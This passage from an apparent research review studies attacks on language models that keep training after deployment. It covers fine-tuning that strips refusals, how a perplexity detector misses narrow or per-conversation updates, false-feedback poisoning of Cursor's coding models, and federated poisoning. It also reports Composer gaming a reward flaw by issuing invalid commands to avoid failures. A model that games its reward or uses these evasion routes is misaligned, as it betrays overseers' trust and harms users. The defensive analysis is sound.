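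| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Antonelli and colleagues report that the average rises from 4% to 17% when each model takes the number of steps that is most harmful for it. The increase is smaller when every model takes the same number of steps, with an average of 13% after one step, 10% after two, 7% after five and 6% after ten. Gemma 7B became slightly safer at every setting.

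The successes were also concentrated on a few requests, while most requests were still refused every time. At each model's worst setting, 8% of replies were harmful on average. If every request had the same 8% chance on each try, 57% would have produced a harmful reply within ten tries, far more than the 17% observed.

The two largest models hardly changed, but the researchers had adapted their training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them separately. Training on the bare prompt also failed on Qwen3 8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS through a commercial fine-tuning service. Hostile adaptation data had a far larger effect than the bare prompt, even on the largest models.

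After two steps, Llama 3 8B refused 10% of a set of harmless requests, down from 30%, which suggests that it had become more compliant in general. Qwen2.5 7B refused more harmless requests after one step (7%, up from 2%), although its compliance with harmful requests had risen the most.

### Broken replies that count as harmful

Training on a single short text can damage a model enough that it produces nonsense, repeats the prompt or fills out an empty template. Antonelli and colleagues found that automatic judges often misclassify such replies as compliant, especially when they begin with an agreeable phrase.

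To measure the problem, they added 50 broken replies from their experiments to 300 replies that people had already labelled. Their judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The size of this drop depends on how many broken replies they chose to add, and it doesn't show how much any particular attack result was inflated. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes it as an overestimate of attack success by up to 13 points.

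Simple rules caught 45 of the 50 broken replies. A second language model, asked whether each reply had any real content, caught all 50 and brought the judge's accuracy to 92%. The success rates in the table above count only replies that passed this second check. Khattar and colleagues describe no such check, which matters because the models in their logs fall back on stock answers.

### Checking the weights after an update

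Antonelli and colleagues also proposed a detector that a provider could run after each update. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, which falls when the model becomes more likely to produce that text. The provider keeps a secret set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply. For pair i, let D_i be the perplexity of that opening before the update minus its perplexity afterwards. The detector computes

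$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}$$

and raises an alarm if d exceeds a limit set separately for each model. A high score means that the update made harmful replies more likely across most of the set.

In tests on four models, the detector caught every update that used hostile data and flagged at most 2% of updates on harmless data. The final test used 50 harmless updates per model, so 2% is one false alarm. The tests didn't include training on the bare prompt. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the secret requests could evade the detector, and they left such attacks to future work.

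Dividing by the standard deviation makes the detector insensitive to narrow changes. If an update lowers perplexity by 50 on one pair and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 5, and d is only 0.1. The limits for the four models ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, so the provider would miss this update.

### Updates that last for a conversation

A chat service could keep updates until the conversation ends, instead of keeping them permanently or discarding them after one reply. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* on four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each model the same series of hostile messages twice, once with frozen weights and once with a training step after each message except the last.

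With frozen weights, the final request succeeded in 34% of cases on a single try and in 44% within ten tries. With updates, these figures rose to 47% and 66%. The conversation alone therefore accounted for much of the success. When the system trained on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same topic, most of the increase disappeared.

The updated weights had an effect even without the earlier conversation. When the researchers gave Qwen3 8B only the final request, the request succeeded within ten tries in 35% of cases with the updated weights and 5% with the original ones. But on requests from other conversations, the updated model complied on a single try only 2% of the time, compared with 1% for the original.

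Antonelli and colleagues' detector looks for a change across many harmful requests, so it missed this attack. On Qwen3 8B it flagged none of the 100 hostile conversations, 73 of which had succeeded on a single try. Setting a new threshold from half of the data didn't help. The researchers also scored each update separately and took the highest score in the conversation. With the original threshold, this method flagged 80% of the hostile conversations and 81% of the harmless ones.

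Checking the messages before training on them worked better. Qwen3Guard, a model that labels unsafe text, flagged a message before the final request in all 100 hostile conversations, on average around the seventh of twelve messages. Feng and colleagues didn't report its false-alarm rate or test it against an attacker trying to evade it. A screen for unsafe text would also let through ordinary instructions like those that raised harmful compliance in Khattar and colleagues' experiments.

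## Which deployed systems update their weights, and which attacks could reach them

The most widely used chatbots don't train on a conversation during the conversation itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, reports that the weights of leading models stay frozen after release. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

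Some products seem to learn because they keep notes. Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (November 2026) that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code records their preferences. According to Transformer, Claude stores such information in a separate database and looks it up later. An attacker might plant a false note, but a note is far easier to find and delete than a change spread over billions of weights.

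### Products that learn from their users

The best-documented exceptions come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns those choices into a reward for reinforcement learning. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

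$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so training favours suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025) reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

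Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before releasing it. In A/B testing, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

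RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of the same kind of system, so other developers can build one. This version is also trained on which suggestions users accept and reject.

Companies also let customers change a model's weights for their own use. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. MVTec has added continual learning to its machine-vision software so that models can adapt to changing manufacturing conditions, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

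### Research prototypes and announced plans

Several prototypes use their weights as a memory for long texts. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model whose attention layers look back over only about 8,000 tokens. To retain older material, the model takes training steps on the text as it reads. In the simplest form, with one step per token, the weights W change as follows:

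$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where ℓ_t is the loss on predicting token t. The full method takes one step per thousand tokens or so, which means about 128 steps for a text of 128,000 tokens. It also trains on its own reply once the reply fills a block of that size.

The steps change only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the part of each block that processes every token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect earlier knowledge. The developers choose the starting weights W₀ to make the average loss after these updates as low as possible:

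$$L(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

At 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. The training objective measures only how well the model predicts its training texts, so it gives no particular protection against a hostile text.

Google's Titans has a small memory module that updates its weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning uses layers that change at different speeds. HOPE, the model built with it, has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and a roboticist quoted in the publication Transformer considers it far from practical use.

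A newer prototype edits its own weights without gradient steps. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a 27-billion-parameter model examined its graded answers to maths problems, found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports that the researchers also had the model repair a deliberately broken version of itself.

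Start-ups have announced more ambitious plans. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights and imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Kleiner Perkins, an investor, describes a product that studies an organisation's data in advance and compresses it into a reusable memory. Oak Lab, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

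### Four questions about each system

What an attacker can do depends on whose data enters an update, whose answers the update affects, how long it lasts and what signal drives it. The table also includes federated adaptation, in which many devices pool their updates. Researchers have attacked a fine-tuning service and simulated the federated attack, but the other entries in the last column are inferred.

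| System | Whose data | Whose answers | How long it lasts | Signal | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (in use) | All users | All users | Until later training changes it | Accepted and rejected suggestions | False feedback from many accounts |
| Cursor Composer (in use) | All users | All users | Until later training changes it | Users' reactions | False feedback, or use of a flaw in the reward |
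| Fine-tuning service (in use) | One customer | Users of that customer's version | As long as the customer keeps it | The customer's examples | Harmful or poisoned examples |
| End-to-end TTT (prototype) | Anyone whose text is in the request | The person who sent the request | One request | Predicting the next token | A hostile passage in a long document |
| Self-rewriting (prototype) | The model's own graded answers | Users of the edited copy | Until someone reverses the edit | Grades | Tampering with the problems or grades |
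| Federated adaptation (experiment) | All devices | All devices | Until later rounds outweigh it | Entropy or pseudo-labels | Poisoned inputs on some devices |

A fine-tuning service gives an attacker the most direct control, but usually only over a private copy of the model. Antonelli and colleagues used hostile training data to remove a 120-billion-parameter model's refusals through a commercial service for less than two dollars, without affecting other customers' models. But if a company builds its training set from outside material, an outsider could poison the company's version and affect everyone who uses it.

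Engram proposes training a model on an organisation's documents, which would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone who could add a document, including an outsider whose emails the system reads, might influence the answers employees get.

### Layer normalisation closes one route between users

The attack on a shared batch works because batch normalisation computes one mean and variance over everybody's inputs. Most language models use layer normalisation or a close variant. For each token t, layer normalisation computes both numbers from that token's own d activations:

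$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{tj}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{tj}-\mu_t)^2$$

Suppose a token in the victim's request has activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2, the variance is 0.5, and the last activation normalizes to 1.41. These numbers stay the same even if the attacker's request contains an activation of 10 million. Attention lets the tokens within a request affect one another, but it doesn't normally connect one user's request to another's.

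A server can therefore run many people's requests together without opening this route. But if it also trains on them together, the attacker has another. Suppose that the system takes one gradient step on n requests:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where g_i is the gradient of the training loss on request i. If g_v is the gradient of the victim's own loss, the attacker's request changes that loss by roughly

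$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\,g_v^\top g_a$$

where g_a is the attacker's gradient. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, this change is positive, so the attacker's request makes the victim's answers worse. The type of normalisation doesn't remove this term. The upside-down pictures that Wu and colleagues submitted did their damage this way, in a network without batch normalisation.

One request among a thousand contributes only a thousandth of the average gradient. But the system keeps the resulting weight change, and the attacker can add to it in the next update, whereas distorted batch statistics normally affect only the current batch.

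End-to-end test-time training avoids this exchange between users if every request starts from the original W₀. A hostile passage of 1,000 tokens could still affect the person who submitted the document, since it would supply the text for about one of the 128 updates made over 128,000 tokens. The fixed MLPs might help preserve refusals, but Tandon and colleagues added them to prevent forgetting.

A provider could also let one attack reach several users by sharing adapted weights between them to save computation. If many employees asked questions about the same long report, the provider might adapt the model to it once and reuse the saved weights for everyone. A hostile passage in the report would then affect all of those employees.

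### False feedback to a coding assistant

None of the TTA attacks applies directly to Cursor, because they exploit models that train on their own predictions, whereas Tab and Composer train on what users do. An attacker would have to corrupt that feedback, for example by using many accounts to accept bad suggestions and reject good ones.

The simplified Tab reward gives a rough idea of the effort. Suppose that honest users accept an insecure suggestion 10% of the time, so training discourages it. If the attacker accounts for a share f of its appearances and always accepts it, the overall acceptance rate is

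$$0.1(1-f) + f$$

which exceeds 25% once f is above one sixth. Suppressing a useful suggestion that honest users accept 40% of the time would take a larger share, 37.5%, from an attacker who always rejects it.

An attacker could not reach these shares for common code, because Tab receives about 25 million requests in 1.5 hours, at a rate of 400 million a day. But a suggestion involving an obscure software library might appear only 300 times in that period, so 51 false acceptances would be enough to make the reward favour it. It is unclear whether so few examples would change the model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches, which should also make it harder to teach the model something narrow.

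Flaws in the reward may be a bigger weakness, since they can change the model's behaviour even without an attacker. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool. Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and Cursor noticed because the editing rate was falling. An attacker who found a similar flaw could try to trigger it.

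Tests before release offer partial protection. Composer has to pass a set of programming tests, which would probably reveal a general loss of skill but not bad behavior limited to code that uses one obscure library. RLinf's version releases a new model if users accept its output more often than the old model's in a test. If the attacker's accounts take part in that test, the same false acceptances that corrupted the training also raise the new model's acceptance rate. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses malicious users, so outsiders can't tell how much false feedback the company already filters out.

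### Poison that spreads through pooled updates

The *FedPoisonTTP* experiments isolate the effect of sharing updates without sharing a batch. Each device adapts an image classifier to its own unlabelled pictures, then sends the server its change in weights, Δ_i, and not the pictures themselves. The server combines the changes into a new shared model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\Delta_i$$

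Here n_i is the number of pictures on device i, and N is the total.

The attacker controls some of the devices but sees only the shared model that the server sends out each round, so they try to predict the next one. They calculate the average change per round from the last few shared models, subtract their own estimated contribution, and assume that the honest devices will keep contributing the remaining change. They then add their own planned update to get a surrogate for the next shared model, and use it to prepare the poisoned pictures. After each round, they correct the surrogate to match the real model's predictions.

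With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the attack lowered the honest devices' accuracy to 78.0% using the surrogate, nearly as low as the 77.4% it reached using the real weights.

The table shows the honest devices' accuracy, in per cent, when every device adapts alone and when the server averages their updates. The figures come from the main tests, in which five of the ten devices are malicious.

| Method and benchmark | Alone, no attack | Alone, attacked | Shared, no attack | Shared, attacked |
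|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 81.8 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 74.8 |
| TENT, CIFAR-100-C | 68.6 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-100-C | 66.2 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 50.7 |

Sharing updates brought almost no benefit here even without an attack. It raised accuracy by 0.1 points in one case and slightly lowered it in the other three. Under attack, the honest devices on CIFAR-100-C were 11 to 12 points less accurate when they shared updates, and CoTTA's accuracy fell below the frozen model's 53.2%. Each device had batches of 100 images to adapt to, and devices with less data might gain more from sharing.

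Iftee and colleagues also tried Wu and colleagues' attack on batch statistics. The honest devices' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 81.0%, compared with 81.2% without an attack. This is as expected, since each honest device computes statistics from its own batches. The attack designed to leave lasting changes in the weights spread best.

Three other ways of combining updates gave results within 0.3 points of plain averaging, but none was designed to resist malicious devices. Iftee and colleagues mention methods that were, such as taking a geometric median of the updates, but didn't test them.

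The main reason not to apply these figures to a real product is that the attacker controls such a large share of the devices. The formal threat model has one malicious device, while the main results use five out of ten. Iftee and colleagues conclude that even one malicious device does noticeable harm, but one in ten is still a far larger share than one phone among millions.

### What it costs to reset, separate or slow down

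Resetting the weights after each request does little harm when the update is only meant to help with that request. For a product like Tab, it would erase the improvement the company is training for. The company can instead keep old versions and restore one after finding an attack. If Cursor discovered a two-week-old attack on Composer, it might have to discard up to 67 updates, at one every five hours, including everything the model had learned from honest users.

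Retraining without the attacker's data would be difficult. Cursor wants each version to learn from interactions with that same version, but the saved interactions would come from versions the company had just discarded. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far.

Keeping each user's weight updates separate prevents one user from harming another, but one person produces too little data, which is a harder problem than storage. A LoRA adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, argues that successful online learning has so far required teaching a model the same thing across millions of users, and gives Tab as an example.

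A compromise is to train one model for each organisation or type of work, which Cursor is exploring for Composer. This limits how far an attack can spread but makes each model easier to influence. For example, fifty malicious accounts would make up 5% of a group of a thousand users, compared with 0.005% of a million.

Updating less often reduces the effect of a short burst of false feedback. Ten thousand false acceptances are 0.04% of Tab's requests over 1.5 hours but 0.0025% over a day. Updating once a day instead of 16 times also slows learning from honest users, and it doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the feedback if the attack continues at the same rate.

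The federated experiments are weak evidence in favour of larger, less frequent updates. When TENT was attacked, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 78.2% with batches of 200 and 71.1% with batches of ten. Iftee and colleagues say that larger batches dilute the poison, but half of each malicious batch was poisoned at every size. Small batches also give noisier statistics, so accuracy might have fallen even without an attack.

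The clearer benefit of waiting is time for testing. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. At its fastest, Cursor produces four or five Composer versions and up to 16 Tab versions a day. Automatic tests can be run at that pace, but a careful search for hidden behaviour may take longer than each version stays in use.
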